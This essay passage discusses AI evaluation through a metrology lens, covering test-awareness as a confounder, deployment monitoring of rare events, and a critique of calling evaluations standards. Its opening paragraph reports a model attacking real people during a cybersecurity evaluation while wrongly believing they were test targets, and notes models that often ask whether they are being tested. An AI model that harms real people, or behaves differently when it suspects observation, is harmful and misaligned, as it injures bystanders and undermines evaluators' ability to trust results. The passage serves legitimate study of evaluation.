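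Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The investigators advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought the situation was simulated. Making tests more lifelike could also teach models that lifelike situations are probably tests.

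Metrologists would treat a model's suspicion that it is being tested as an influence quantity, something that affects a reading without being the thing measured. Temperature is the usual example. An examiner who can't remove its effect tests the meter hot and cold and reports the difference. Similarly, an evaluator could run the same tasks with and without a line saying that they are a test, and print both results on the certificate. But a small difference could have two explanations. The model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have guessed both times that it was being tested. The second is a serious possibility for a model that, in 96% of runs, considers whether it is being tested.

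A comparison with real use avoids this problem, and OpenAI has started to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests. But usually only the developer has the records, and they provide little evidence about rare events. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 sessions, an auditor who reads 1,000 of them has less than a 10% chance of seeing it.

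### Calling a test a standard

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) raise the remaining objection in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, an essay for the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. They argue that companies and governments give AI evaluations unearned legitimacy by describing them in the language of standards.

Abdu and Jacobs use "standards" to mean written ones, such as an agreed procedure for testing a medical device, rather than objects like an inspector's prover. Written standards are technical, but they also depend on consensus among experts and usually on approval by a recognised body. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting procedures and rules about balanced representation. In most industries, people first agree on the standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the evaluation comes first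 and takes the place of the agreement.

They think this shifts power in two ways. A company that writes a test for child safety or election misinformation begins to look like an expert on children or elections, although its staff are experts on AI. Questions about whose safety counts also begin to look technical. They cite the June 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations at the centre of its work. They also cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told a Senate subcommittee that testing AI was a much younger science than testing cars and aeroplanes and needed funding. They think the comparison supports delaying regulation and keeps industry's technical experts at the centre of it.

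Amodei's remark can be read more charitably, since a regulator does need working tests before it can enforce limits. The essay's evidence is also mainly statements by companies and officials, which do not show that anyone trusted a test more because it was called a standard. But other research supports the essay's premise that the tests contain value judgements. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical studies for the European Commission's research centre and concluded that no benchmark is neutral. They also emphasise that benchmarks shape AI as well as describing it, because developers train their models to do well on them.

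The objection applies to a calibration scheme. If a national institute certified the scorer of a "safety benchmark", buyers might reasonably think the institute had endorsed the benchmark's idea of safety, when it had checked only that the scorer followed the marking guide.

One answer is that measurement standards were political settlements too. Parliament took decades to agree on the Imperial gallon, and nobody now thinks the gallon is illegitimate because politicians and merchants argued about it. Abdu and Jacobs concede much of this, noting that firms have used standards as marketing and pushed for complicated ones to keep competitors out. They don't expect evaluations to become fair simply by becoming more like standards.

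The history shows that a measurement with political origins can have authority, but it is less helpful to today's AI benchmarks. A body with the power to define the gallon did so, whereas many AI tests come from the companies whose products they measure. The size of a gallon also matters little once everyone uses the same one, because prices adjust. But if a marking guide for harmful answers treats frank advice about contraception as harmful, universal adoption would make matters worse for the people who need that advice.

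The assize of bread is a closer precedent for AI scores than the gallon is, because its table combined a measurement with a judgement about how much a baker deserved to earn. In eighteenth-century Oxford, accurate weighing helped that questionable judgement pass as fact. Abdu and Jacobs fear something very similar from AI evaluations.

Their remedy is to agree on standards before writing the tests, with experts in the relevant harm and the people affected taking part. NIST's draft guidance and the international network's July advice cover how to run a test, but they don't settle which tests should count or what a safe answer is.

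A calibration service could start before those decisions are made, but it would have to show on the certificate who wrote the marking guide and what choices they made, and avoid the word "safe". The guide itself needs a different process. For a test of medical advice, doctors and patients would decide what counts as a dangerous answer before any developer sees how its model scores.
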